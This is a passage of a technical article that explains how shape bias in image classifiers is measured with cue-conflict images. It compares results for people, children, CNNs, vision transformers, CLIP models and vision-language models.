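| All labels | 4% | 21% | 75% | 16% |
| Restricted labels | 20% | 30% | 50% | 40% |

By the reported figures, the restriction more than doubles the shape bias, but it isn't obvious which restriction was used. Kim and colleagues write that the standard evaluation typically allows only the image's own shape and texture classes as answers. The shape and texture matches would then have to add up to 100%, but they add up to 50%. The figures fit a restriction to the 16 classes much better, and Geirhos and colleagues originally used that restriction.

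The implied 40% also conflicts with the restricted shape bias that Kim and colleagues list for each of their 14 CNNs. Thirteen of the scores are below 30%, the highest is 50.4% for InceptionV3, and the mean is 19.5%. The shape bias implied by average accuracies is a weighted mean of these scores, with more weight on networks that name a parent more often. Even if InceptionV3 had named a parent in every image, the result could be no higher than about 32%. The averages and the list therefore can't both come from the same test of the same networks.

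With all labels allowed, the mean shape bias in the list is 17.1%, close to the implied 16%. ResNet-50's shape bias is 19.4% with all labels and 22.2% with restricted ones. Going by the list, restricting the labels raises shape bias only slightly, although it may still change how many images get the label of either parent image.

Allowing all labels uses the answer the network would actually give. The case for using 16 classes is that people choose from the same 16, and a fair comparison needs the same options for both. The restricted answer shows which of the 16 the network ranks highest, which is legitimate to measure as long as nobody mistakes it for the network's first choice among all labels. Allowing only the two parents is harder to justify for measuring recognition, because one of them wins even if the network ranks them 400th and 500th.

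Networks trained on another image collection need their own conversion from labels to the 16 classes. When Geirhos and colleagues tested a network trained on Open Images, 15 of the classes were already among its labels. For the remaining class, keyboard, they used "computer keyboard", since Open Images distinguishes computer keyboards from musical ones.

### Mean reciprocal rank

As an alternative, Kim and colleagues propose a score that uses the whole ranking. They take the rank $r$ of the correct shape label among all the network's labels and calculate $1/r$, so first place counts 1, second place 1/2 and hundredth place 1/100. The mean over all images is the mean reciprocal rank, which they call shape sensitivity. Texture sensitivity is the same calculation for the texture label:

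$$\text{Shape-Sens}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_{\text{shape},i}},\qquad \text{Texture-Sens}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_{\text{texture},i}}$$

Here is an example with four invented images:

| Image | Rank of shape label | Rank of texture label | Reciprocal ranks (shape, texture) | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5, 1 | Texture parent |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1, 0.25 | Shape parent |
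| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.2, 0.5 | Neither |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 0.1, 1 | Texture parent |

The shape sensitivity is 1.8/4 = 0.45, and the texture sensitivity is 2.75/4, or about 0.69. Dividing the shape sensitivity by the sum of the two gives a shape preference of 39.6%. The ordinary shape bias is 33.3%, because the network gave one shape answer and two texture answers. Image 3 doesn't count towards the shape bias, but it affects the reciprocal ranks because the network ranked both parents fairly high.

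This score doesn't require restricting the labels or discarding images. But dropping from first to second place lowers it by half a point, and dropping from second to third lowers it by only a sixth, whatever the probabilities are. For the cat in elephant skin, the best cat label could be in fourth place and score 0.25, although all cat labels together have at most 0.1% of the probability.

Changing to ranks doesn't fix the problem with ratios either, because sensitivities of 0.08 and 0.02 give the same preference as 0.8 and 0.2. Reporting the two sensitivities separately, as Kim and colleagues do, helps, and it works just as well for shape match and texture match.

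### Pooling the images or averaging over classes

The formula for shape bias pools all the images. One can also calculate a shape bias for each class, for example from the 75 conflicts with the shape of a knife, and then take the mean or median of the 16 results. Three invented classes with 75 images each show the difference:

| Shape class | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
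| A | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| B | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| C | 3 | 27 | 10% |
| All three pooled | 45 | 55 | 45% |

The pooled score is 45%, the mean of the three class scores is 33.3%, and their median is 10%. Pooling gives class A the most weight because the network named a parent in 50 of its images, against 20 and 30 for the others. The mean counts every class equally, and the median is unaffected by how far A is from the rest. The pooled score suggests a network with almost no preference, even though none of the three classes is that balanced.

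Geirhos and colleagues show the spread over classes as box plots in the 2021 study instead of reducing it to one number. However, each class's score rests on few answers. If a network never correctly identifies either the shape or the texture of the images in some class, the shape bias for that class is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. Class scores also depend on whether one sorts the images by shape or by texture, since a network may do well on images with a knife's shape and badly on those with a knife's texture.

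## What does a confusion matrix show that the score hides?

A network with a shape bias of 54% may classify by shape about half the time in every class, or it may usually do so for clocks and rarely for cats. A confusion matrix, which counts how often the network gives each answer for each class, shows which is true.

For ordinary photographs, such a matrix has a row for each true class and a column for each answer, or the other way round. Correct answers lie on the diagonal and errors off it. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) includes one for people who saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds. When the photograph showed a cat, people chose "cat" in 93 of 120 trials (77.5%). They chose "dog" in 11.7% of the trials, and in 1.7% they didn't answer in time. People mostly mixed up animals such as bears, cats and dogs, whereas the networks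 often confused cars with trucks.

Results by class can also change the explanation for a low average. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, found that children aged four to six recognised fewer objects in undistorted photographs than adults did. The children did nearly as well as adults on airplanes and cars, but much worse on clocks (36% correct against 97%). Huber and colleagues therefore suspect that the children scored lower because they hadn't yet learned some of the classes, not because they were worse at recognising objects in general.

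### Two parents and one answer

A cue-conflict image has no single true class, so the table has to record each image's shape parent, texture parent and answer. The count $n_{sta}$ is the number of images with shape parent $s$, texture parent $t$ and answer $a$. For the standard set, the table has 240 ordered pairs of classes with 16 possible answers each, or 3,840 cells. One network gives only 1,200 answers, so most cells are empty.

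Adding up over the textures gives an ordinary matrix of answers against shape parents. Adding up over the shapes gives one of answers against texture parents:

$$S_{sa}=\sum_t n_{sta},\qquad T_{ta}=\sum_s n_{sta}$$

The diagonal cell $S_{cc}$ counts the images with the shape of class $c$ that the network called $c$, and $T_{cc}$ does the same for texture. With $N$ conflict images in total,

$$\text{shape match}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c S_{cc},\qquad \text{texture match}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c T_{cc}$$

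A conflict image cannot be on both diagonals, because its shape and texture come from different classes. The 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same class can be on both, which is another reason to remove them.

### A worked example

Suppose a network can output only "cat", "elephant" or "clock", and we test it on ten images for each ordered pair of these classes. The numbers are invented.

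| Shape parent | Texture parent | Shape answers | Texture answers | Third-class answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Elephant | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Elephant | Cat | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Cat | Clock | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Clock | Cat | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Elephant | Clock | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Clock | Elephant | 7 | 2 | 1 |

The network named the shape parent 29 times and the texture parent 25 times, so the pooled shape bias is 29/54, or 54%. With only three classes, a third-class answer must be the one remaining class, so we can also fill in both matrices:

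| Parent | "Cat" | "Elephant" | "Clock" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat shape | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Elephant shape | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Clock shape | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Cat texture | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Elephant texture | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Clock texture | 4 | 5 | 11 |

The diagonal of the three shape rows adds up to 5 + 9 + 15 = 29 of the 60 images, a shape match of 48%. The diagonal of the texture rows adds up to 25, a texture match of 42%.

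The network labeled eight cat-shaped images "elephant". Seven of them had elephant texture, so the answer matched the texture. The eighth had clock texture, and "elephant" matched neither its shape nor its texture. The shape matrix puts all eight in one cell, and only the three-way table separates them.

The shape bias is 5/18, or 28%, for images with a cat's shape, 50% for elephant shapes, and 15/18, or 83%, for clock shapes. The pooled figure of 54% is close to the result for elephants but far from the results for cats and clocks.

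This network rarely classifies an image as "cat", whether the cat supplied the shape or the texture. Among the images where its output matched one of the two parents, it chose "cat" for 5 of the 18 with a cat's shape and 5 of the 18 with a cat's texture. Its low shape bias on cat-shaped images therefore doesn't show that it relies on texture to classify cats. If we sort the same outputs by texture parent, the images with cat texture have a shape bias of 72%.

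### Swapping the parents

Combining the results for each shape-texture pair with those for its reverse separates a preference for a cue from a preference for a class. Across a cat with elephant texture and an elephant with cat texture, each class supplies the shape once and the texture once. In these 20 images, the network gave 2 + 5 = 7 shape answers and 7 + 4 = 11 texture answers. It answered "elephant" 7 + 5 = 12 times and "cat" 2 + 4 = 6 times. So for these two classes, it chose texture more often than shape, and "elephant" more often than "cat" by a wider margin.

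| Classes | Shape answers | Texture answers | Answers by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and elephant | 7 | 11 | Elephant 12, cat 6 |
| Cat and clock | 11 | 7 | Clock 14, cat 4 |
| Elephant and clock | 11 | 7 | Clock 12, elephant 6 |

A network that labeled all 20 cat and elephant images "elephant" would give ten shape answers and ten texture answers, so it would have a complete preference for one class but none for shape or texture. A network that always classified by texture would label ten images "cat" and ten "elephant", so it would have a complete preference for texture but none for either class.

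A simple model makes it clearer what the swap cancels out. Let $u_c$ be the strength of class $c$'s shape as a cue and $v_c$ the strength of its texture. For an image with the shape of A and the texture of B, assume that the logarithm of the odds of a shape answer against a texture answer is $u_A-v_B$. For the reversed image it is $u_B-v_A$. The sum and the difference of the two are

$$(u_A+u_B)-(v_A+v_B)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(u_A+v_A)-(u_B+v_B)$$

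The sum of the two log odds compares the two shapes with the two textures, and their difference compares class A with class B across both cues. If A is the cat and B the elephant, the log odds are $\ln(2/7)=-1.25$ and $\ln(5/4)=0.22$. Their sum, −1.03, favours texture, and their difference, −1.48, favours the elephant.

Clocks may come out ahead because the network tends to label any image "clock", or because photographs of clocks are easier to recognise, whether they supply the shape or the texture. The images without a clock parent help to decide between these explanations. In the example, the network labelled 2 of the 20 cat-elephant images "clock", and it used "cat" and "elephant" just as often when neither parent fitted. So the clocks' lead probably comes from the clocks in the images, not from a general tendency to use that label.

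The standard set takes shapes from one collection of photographs and textures from another, so swapping which class supplies the shape and which supplies the texture also changes the photographs used. A poor photograph of a cat's fur therefore weakens the cat's texture without affecting its shape.

A network's tendency to predict some classes more than others has fairly little effect on the pooled shape bias, because every class supplies the shape as often as the texture. However, it can distort the score for a single class. Before interpreting a low shape bias for knives, for example, it makes sense to check whether the network also rarely predicts "knife" when knives supply the texture.

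### What third-class answers reveal

The third-class answers that the shape bias leaves out can arise in several ways, which leave different patterns in the three-way table.

Some networks fall back on a default class when they can't make much of an image. The same answer then turns up with all kinds of parents. In the 2017 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues observed this with noisy photographs. At one level of noise, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92% of the images and GoogLeNet for 86%, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 63%. The favoured class differed between networks and between kinds of distortion. To measure how evenly a network spreads its answers, they used the entropy

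$$H=-\sum_{a=1}^{16}p_a\log_2 p_a$$

where $p_a$ is the share of answers that name class $a$. It is 4 bits if all 16 answers are equally common and 0 if the network always gives the same one. Under strong noise, AlexNet and GoogLeNet came close to 0, whereas people still spread their answers over the classes. In the standard set, every class is a parent equally often, so a low entropy would be a sign of a default class there too.

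Other third-class answers are confusions between similar classes. If a network calls a cat in elephant skin "dog", the answer matches neither parent, but the network may well have used the shape, since cats and dogs have similar outlines. Of the 75 conflict images with a cat's shape, 70 have a texture other than dog. If the network often answers "dog" for these 70 but rarely for bottles and clocks with the same textures, the cat's shape is the likely cause. If it answers "dog" about equally often for all shapes, "dog" is probably a default class. Confusions between similar classes can make a network look less sensitive to shape than it is, because the shape match counts only the exact class.

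A source photograph may also be unrecognisable in the finished image. Third-class answers can then pile up on the images made from that photograph, a pattern that is visible only when the answers are sorted by source file instead of by class. But an illegible shape doesn't necessarily lead to a third-class answer. Kim and colleagues point to a keyboard whose shape disappears under elephant texture. If the texture is clear, a network may answer "elephant", which raises its texture match.

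### Confusion difference matrices

To compare people with a network, Geirhos and colleagues introduced the confusion difference matrix in the 2017 study. They subtract one confusion matrix from the other, cell by cell, and then test whether each difference is larger than chance would produce. For true class $c$ and answer $a$, the entry is

$$D_{ca}=p^{\text{people}}_{ca}-p^{\text{network}}_{ca}$$

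where $p_{ca}$ is the share of images of class $c$ that received answer $a$. People answered "cat" for 77.5% of the cats and VGG-16 for 96.8%, so this entry is −19.3 percentage points.

The test treats the 120 human trials with a cat as 120 tosses of a weighted coin. If people had the same rate $p$ as the network, the probability of exactly $k$ "cat" answers in $n$ trials would be

$$\Pr(K=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

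With $n=120$ and $p=0.968$, the expected number of "cat" answers is about 116. A count of 93 or lower would almost never occur by chance, so the difference is significant.

The matrix has 272 cells, one for each combination of 16 classes and 17 possible responses, including no response. At the usual 5% significance level, about 14 cells could look significant by chance. Geirhos and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by 272, and count a cell as significant only if its p-value is below about 0.018%.

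They also matched the overall accuracies, because otherwise a less accurate observer would differ from a more accurate one along the whole diagonal. For noisy photographs, this meant adding much more noise to the images shown to people than to those shown to the networks. When both were right about 80% of the time, few cells differed significantly. The error patterns differed more at an accuracy of about 46%, and more still at about 17%, mainly because the networks increasingly chose their default classes.

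Van Dyck and Gruber (2020), in *Seeing eye-to-eye?*, used the same kind of matrix to compare how 65 people and three networks classified photographs of seven kinds of apes, monkeys and lemurs. They distorted the photographs with a whirl effect or tinted them, and found that people and networks made largely independent errors.

For cue-conflict images, one can subtract the network's confusion matrix from people's twice, once with the images grouped by shape and once by texture. If people classify by shape and the network by texture, people have higher values on the diagonal of the shape matrix, and the network has higher values on the diagonal of the texture matrix. The shape bias already reflects this difference. The cells off the diagonal also show, for instance, whether people confuse the shape of a cat with that of a dog more often than the network does.

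### Error consistency

Two networks can have identical confusion matrices and still disagree about individual images. Each might answer "cat" for two of the five images that combine a cat's shape with an elephant's texture, but not for the same two. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, criticise comparisons of confusion matrices for losing this information. They propose error consistency, which measures whether two observers make errors on the same images.

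The observed overlap $c_{obs}$ is the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. Two accurate observers will often agree by chance, so one also needs the overlap expected from independent observers with accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$:

$$c_{exp}=p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

Error consistency is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters, applied to these two numbers:

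$$\kappa=\frac{c_{obs}-c_{exp}}{1-c_{exp}}$$

Suppose one observer is right on 80% of the images and the other on 60%. The expected overlap is 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56. If they are both right or both wrong on 70% of the images, $\kappa$ is 0.14/0.44, or about 0.32. A value of 0 means no more overlap than chance, 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and negative values mean they tend to fail on different ones. The numerator is twice the covariance between their records of right and wrong answers, so $\kappa$ is a rescaled covariance, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) notes.

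Geirhos and colleagues applied this measure to the 1,280 images of the standard set:

| Comparison | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| Two people (average) | 0.331 |
| ResNet-50 and people | 0.068 |
| AlexNet and people | 0.080 |
| CORnet-S and people | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S is a recurrent network modelled on the primate visual system, but it fails on much the same images as ResNet-50. Across 16 CNNs, higher accuracy on ImageNet didn't bring higher consistency with people. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and CNNs very likely use different strategies.

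Error consistency requires a definition of an error, which is hard to give for an image with two labels. If either label counts as correct, a person who says "cat" and a network that says "elephant" are both right about the cat with elephant skin. The measure then counts their answers as agreement, even though the image is meant to reveal the difference between them.

If only the shape parent counts as correct, a network that classifies by texture is wrong most of the time, and this alone keeps $\kappa$ low. Suppose a person names the shape parent in 80% of the images and a network does so in 12%, about the same as Hermann and colleagues' baseline ResNet-50. They can both be right or both be wrong on at most 32% of the images, and we would expect 27.2% by chance. So $\kappa$ can't exceed 0.048/0.728, or about 0.07. Under this definition, a value like 0.068 could be close to the maximum, and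 it would show little more than that the network rarely classifies by shape.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that two observers with very different accuracies can't have a high $\kappa$. For observers with equal accuracy, they interpret $\kappa$ as the share of images on which one observer copies the other's outcome, assuming it is right or wrong independently on the rest. A value of 0.331 would mean copying the outcome on about a third of the images.

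Klein and colleagues estimated how precise such values are by resampling the images many times and recalculating $\kappa$. In their simulations, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 images. When they reanalysed two influential benchmarks, the gap between people and networks remained, but many of the differences between networks were not significant. The small differences between AlexNet, ResNet-50 and CORnet-S in the table are therefore weak grounds for ranking them.

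People also differ a lot from each other. In an experiment on visual grouping, *More Accurate, Less Human* reports an average of 0.489 between two people, with pairs ranging from 0.150 to 0.812. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of unusual images for networks trained on web data, gives values of 0.15 to 0.45 between newer networks and people. Neither test used cue-conflict images, so these values aren't directly comparable with those for the standard set.

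Researchers normally apply Cohen's kappa to the answers themselves, which avoids the question of what counts as an error. The observed overlap is then the share of images for which both observers gave the same answer. The expected overlap is $\sum_a p_{ia}p_{ja}$, where $p_{ia}$ is the share of observer $i$'s answers that name class $a$. This version distinguishes "cat" from "elephant" without treating either as correct, and it also uses answers that name a third class.

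### How small can a cell be?

The standard set has only five images for each ordered pair, which is too few to draw conclusions about a pair. Suppose a network gives three shape answers for the five cats with elephant texture. The Clopper-Pearson method gives a 95% interval of about 15% to 95% for the true rate. If the true rate were at the lower end, three or more shape answers out of five would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, three or fewer would be equally rare. The network might therefore go by shape rarely with such images, or almost always.

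Larger groups narrow the interval. In each row below, 60% of the answers are shape answers.

| Group of conflict images | Images | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One ordered pair | 5 | 15–95% |
| A pair and its reverse | 10 | 26–88% |
| One shape class | 75 | 48–71% |
| Animal shapes with textures of man-made objects | 275 | 54–66% |
| All conflicts | 1,200 | 57–63% |

These intervals are for the shape match. Those for the shape bias are wider because it excludes answers that name a third class. If 40% of the answers do so, the shape bias for a class is based on about 45 images instead of 75, and the interval for a shape bias of 60% is 44–74%.

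The real intervals are even wider because the images share source photographs. Scores by shape class, which use ten photographs each, are somewhat more reliable than scores by texture class, which use three. Resampling whole source photographs instead of single images estimates the uncertainty better, although three photographs are too few for this to work well.

Adding participants doesn't solve the problem. If ten people classify every image, they give 50 answers for each ordered pair, but all 50 are about the same five images. We learn more about how people see those five images and nothing about how they would classify images made from other cats and elephant skins.

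Small cells also undermine the binomial test, because it treats one side's rate as exactly known. Suppose none of the 50 human answers for a pair is "dog", while a network says "dog" for two of the five images. Geirhos and colleagues replaced a network rate of zero with 0.1% in their tests. If we replace a human rate of zero in the same way, the probability of two or more "dog" answers out of five is about 0.001%, which is significant even after correcting for 3,840 cells. But with no "dog" in 50 answers, the true human rate could be as high as 7%. At that rate, the network's result would occur about 4% of the time, which is far from significant after the correction.

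For the standard set, it is safe to compare the pooled results and reasonably safe to compare large blocks, such as animals and man-made objects. A block should include the reversed pairs so that a preference for animals isn't mistaken for a preference for shape. Results for single classes can support claims about large differences, such as 28% against 83%, if one reports the intervals and keeps in mind that the most extreme of 16 classes may be extreme partly by chance. Results for single pairs are useful for little beyond finding images worth looking at.

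Published analyses of cue-conflict answers mostly break them down by class. Geirhos and colleagues plotted how people's and networks' answers split between shape and texture for each of the 16 classes in the original study. They also plotted the share of answers that named a parent, which makes it possible to see where the split rests on few answers. Kim and colleagues ranked the classes by how often networks named the shape parent. The ranking resembled the one for edge drawings, but not the one for silhouettes.

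Huber and colleagues give the same kind of split for four age groups of children, for adults and for five networks, using 240 of the images, or 15 per class. Their three adults gave at most 45 answers per class, and the 21 youngest children together gave about 48, because many stopped early. These are enough answers to show that people go by shape in most classes, but too few to tell in which class a four-year-old differs from an adult.

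## Do people and networks go by shape or by texture?

When people name either parent of an image in the standard set, they almost always name the shape parent. The CNNs tested alongside them in 2018 mostly named the texture parent. Many newer networks fall in between, and image generators used as classifiers have favored shape as strongly as people do.

### The 2018 experiment

Geirhos and colleagues showed all 1,280 images to ten people between 20 and 29 years old. The participants sat in a dark cabin, a little over a metre from a screen on which each image was less than six centimetres wide. One trial had four steps:

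1. A small square marked the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds.
2. The cue-conflict image appeared there for a fraction of a second.
3. A pattern of random noise replaced it for 200 milliseconds.
4. Icons for the 16 classes appeared in a four-by-four grid, and the participant had 1.5 seconds to click on one. Only the last click counted, so people could correct themselves.

The second step lasts 300 milliseconds according to the study's main text, but 200 according to its appendix. The shorter time is very likely correct, because only with it do the steps add up to the 2,200 milliseconds that the appendix gives for a whole trial. Huber and colleagues, who later adapted the procedure, also cite 200 milliseconds.

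The short display and the noise should make the comparison with CNNs fairer. A CNN of this kind processes a picture in a single pass from the first layer to the last, while later stages of the human visual system also send signals back to earlier ones. The noise limits the time for this feedback.

Before the experiment, participants practised on 320 ordinary photographs. A wrong answer produced a low beep, and the screen highlighted the correct icon. They got no such feedback on the cue-conflict images. They were told to click on the object category they saw and to guess if unsure, and that there was no right or wrong answer. Unlike participants in the experiments with ordinary objects, they couldn't earn a bonus for accuracy. The procedure therefore didn't reward either cue, although the icons may have encouraged shape answers because they depict each class by its shape.

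Geirhos and colleagues then gave the same images to four CNNs trained on ImageNet:

| Observer | Shape bias | Texture answers per shape answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 0.04 |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 1.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 2.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 3.5 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 4.8 |

People chose the shape parent about 23 times as often as the texture parent. All four networks chose texture more often than shape, but by very different margins. AlexNet, the oldest, was fairly close to an even split, while VGG-16 chose texture almost five times as often as shape. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images showed much the same preference as one trained on ImageNet, and so did three other ImageNet networks, one very deep, one very wide and one very compact.

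These percentages are less exact than they look. Hermann and colleagues measured a shape bias of 29.8% for their own AlexNet, 13 points below the figure in the table, although both networks learned from ImageNet's labels. Details of the training or evaluation can evidently produce a gap of this size. The gap between people and each of the four networks is at least 53 points, too large to explain this way.

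### Telling people which cue to use

To find out whether people can depart from their default under a neutral instruction, Geirhos and colleagues showed the same 1,280 images to two more groups of ten. They told one group to ignore the textures and click on the shape category. The results were almost exactly the same as with the neutral instruction, which suggests that the people given the neutral instruction had gone by shape unprompted.

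The other group had to ignore the shapes and click on the texture category. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) puts this group's shape bias at about 70%, which means they still chose the shape category more than twice as often as the texture category. They were also slower, with a median reaction time of 942 milliseconds, compared with 828 for the neutral group and 827 for the shape group.

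Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people find it extremely difficult to ignore shape. But their participants may also have failed to go by texture because they couldn't tell what it was. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shape in some of the standard images and the texture in others. Agreement between participants, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture.

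If people often disagree about which texture an image has, a participant who must name the texture within 1.5 seconds will sometimes have only the shape to judge by. The 70% figure probably reflects both difficulties. One could separate them by looking only at images whose texture most people can identify given enough time.

### Children

The ten adults had at least 20 years to learn to go by shape. To see how early the preference appears, Huber and colleagues tested 52 children aged four to 15 in Bern, along with three adults. They mixed 240 of the standard images with 160 ordinary colour photographs, partly to keep the task intuitive.

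They also made the procedure easier for children. The image and the noise each lasted 300 milliseconds, and the child then had unlimited time to answer. The child pointed to one of 16 icons on a laminated sheet, and the experimenter clicked on the answer. Each child played a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide in training, collected points, and could stop after any block of 20 pictures. To explain the strange images, the experimenter said that someone had left the pictures in the sun and some had stuck together.

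| Age group | Participants | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 years | 21 | 87.6% |
| 7–9 years | 11 | 90.9% |
| 10–12 years | 12 | 93.5% |
| 13–15 years | 8 | 93.2% |
| Adults | 3 | 96.7% |

Huber and colleagues find no sign that children switch strategies as they grow up. Even the youngest group chose shape about seven times as often as texture.

Answers still change somewhat with age. Among answers that name either the shape class or the texture class, texture accounts for 12.4% in the youngest children and 3.3% in adults. The preference for shape may grow a little with age, or the difference may arise because children know some classes less well. A child who doesn't recognise the shape of a clock can't answer "clock", but may still recognise the fur that covers it. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and three adults are too few to estimate the adult rate precisely.

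The study by Huber and colleagues also does not show when children's preference for shape begins, because it tested nobody under four. Younger children would have needed a different procedure, and the researchers note that four-year-olds are already quite old by the standards of developmental research. Earlier studies they cite found that, in the first two years of life, children begin to recognise objects by their overall shape instead of local features and to extend new names to objects of the same shape. These findings make an early shape preference on cue-conflict images plausible, but the studies used other tasks and did not measure it.

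### Networks trained on more images

Huber and colleagues tested five CNNs on the same 240 images. Of the two trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, VGG-19 had a shape bias of 8.0% and ResNeXt had 25.5%. The style transfer also used VGG-19, which may partly explain that network's low score.

The other three were trained on much larger collections. BiT-M, trained on 14 million images, had a shape bias of 57.2%, and SWSL, trained on 940 million, had one of 55.9%. For SWAG, trained on 3.6 billion images, the published table gives 45% shape and 65% texture. These add up to 110%, so at least one of them is wrong. If only one is wrong, SWAG's shape bias is either 45% or 35%, both lower than BiT-M's.

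CNNs can therefore go by shape about as often as by texture, but in this comparison the score didn't keep rising with the number of images. The networks also differ in size and training method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

Huber and colleagues estimate that a five-year-old has seen roughly 11 to 85 million images, depending on whether one counts a new image every eight seconds or about every second. SWSL was trained on at least ten times as many different images but had a much lower shape bias than the children. The number of images people have seen therefore can't by itself explain why they go by shape.

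### Vision transformers and image-text training

After 2020, many researchers switched from CNNs to vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches. Unlike a CNN with its small filters, a vision transformer can combine information from any two patches in every layer, however far apart they are.

Many newer networks also learn from captions. CLIP, for example, consists of one network for images and one for text, trained together so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. To classify a picture, researchers run the 16 class names through the text network and choose the name whose numbers are most similar to the picture's, so they don't need to convert from ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

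Gavrikov and colleagues tested networks of both kinds on the 1,200 conflicts in 2024. They report the shape bias and the share of answers that name either parent, from which one can calculate the other columns of this table:

| Network | Shape match | Texture match | Third-class answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 15.0% | 52.3% | 32.7% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 18.8% | 47.0% | 34.2% | 28.6% |
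| Vision transformer ViT-B/16, larger ImageNet | 28.9% | 34.8% | 36.3% | 45.4% |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 14.9% | 56.9% | 28.2% | 20.8% |
| CLIP with a large vision transformer | 50.1% | 33.7% | 16.3% | 59.8% |
| The same, retrained on ImageNet | 26.6% | 56.2% | 17.3% | 32.1% |
| EVA02-CLIP-E, 5 billion parameters | 53.8% | 32.3% | 13.8% | 62.5% |
| EVA02-CLIP-8B, 8 billion parameters | 50.0% | 38.3% | 11.7% | 56.6% |

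ViT-B/16 gave nearly twice as many shape answers as ResNet-50 and far fewer texture answers. However, it was first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, so the two models differ in more than architecture. BiT-M, a CNN trained on more images than ResNet-50, scored at least as high as ViT-B/16, though on a subset of the test images.

CLIP with a large transformer gave more than three times as many shape answers as ResNet-50. Learning from captions isn't enough to produce this increase, because CLIP with a ResNet-50 scored no higher than an ordinary ResNet-50. Greater size doesn't guarantee more shape answers either. The eight-billion-parameter EVA02-CLIP named either the shape or the texture slightly more often than the five-billion-parameter version, but more of its answers were textures.

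The wording around the class names made little difference to shape bias. Gavrikov and colleagues tried the bare names, "a photo of a" followed by the name, and a combination of 80 phrases. Each network's shape bias varied by at most about three points across these options.

Retraining had a much larger effect. After CLIP's transformer learned to predict ImageNet's labels, its shape answers fell from 50.1% to 26.6% and its texture answers rose from 33.7% to 56.2%. The share of answers that matched neither shape nor texture hardly changed, so the lower score reflects a shift from shape to texture.

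This may help to explain a 2026 result from Kim and colleagues. They tested three transformers from OpenCLIP, a family of networks trained in the same way as CLIP, and found no clear preference for shape on the standard set. For two of the three, the score didn't differ significantly from 50%. They regard this as a failure of the images, since they expect image-text training to favour shape. But they classified the images by training a new final layer on ImageNet, with the rest of the network unchanged, instead of using class names. Such a layer can learn to give more weight to texture, although it can't change the network as deeply as full retraining. Classifying the same images with class names would show how much of the result is due to the final layer.

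### Image generators as classifiers

A program that generates pictures from descriptions can also classify a picture by finding which of the 16 class names best accounts for it. Gavrikov and colleagues wrote in 2024 that such generative classifiers were the only models known to match the human shape bias. This implies that even the 22-billion-parameter vision transformer that Google researchers presented in 2023 had not matched it, although that model is almost three times as large as the largest network in the table.

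A generative classifier differs from ResNet-50 in several ways, including its training data, size and use of text. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) examines models that both generate and classify images, with an adjustable balance between the two tasks. Their shape bias varied with this balance. These models can also change a test image step by step into one to which they assign a higher probability. On cue-conflict images, a few of these steps shifted some models further towards shape and others towards texture, again depending on the balance.

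The purely generative version's classification layer had never been trained, so its answers were erratic and its score doesn't show whether it represents shape.

### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models such as GPT-4V take a picture and a written question and reply with text. Most open models combine an image encoder, often CLIP's, with a large language model. The encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, and a connecting layer converts these into a form the language model can process along with the question.

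Gavrikov and colleagues tested 23 such models in two ways, starting a new conversation for every image. In the multiple-choice test, they asked which option best described the image, listed the 16 classes from "A. airplane" to "P. truck", and told the model to answer with the letter. A program accepted the letter, the class name, or a longer answer containing the letter, and counted anything it couldn't interpret as wrong. Four models didn't follow the instructions well enough to get a score, which left 19.

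In the second test, they asked for a short description of the image. Another network converted the description and each of the 16 class names into vectors, and the class whose vector was most similar to the description's became the answer. If the description was "a cat sitting on the floor", the answer would be "cat". This method always produces a class, even when the description names none, such as "a black and white pattern", so a separate language model also listed the classes that each description mentioned.

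| Model | Multiple choice: shape bias | Parent named | Description: shape bias | Parent named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP Vicuna-7B | 73.8% | 72% | 67.7% | 81% |
| InternVL-Chat 1.1 | 68.3% | 89% | 73.2% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision | 64.1% | 82% | 63.2% | 68% |
| Qwen-VL Max | 62.4% | 86% | 69.7% | 69% |
| LLaVA v1.5 7B | 61.4% | 81% | 61.4% | 76% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 56.0% | 74% | 66.2% | 58% |
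| GPT-4V | 47.9% | 70% | 53.6% | 53% |
| Qwen-VL Chat | no score | no score | 38.2% | 67% |

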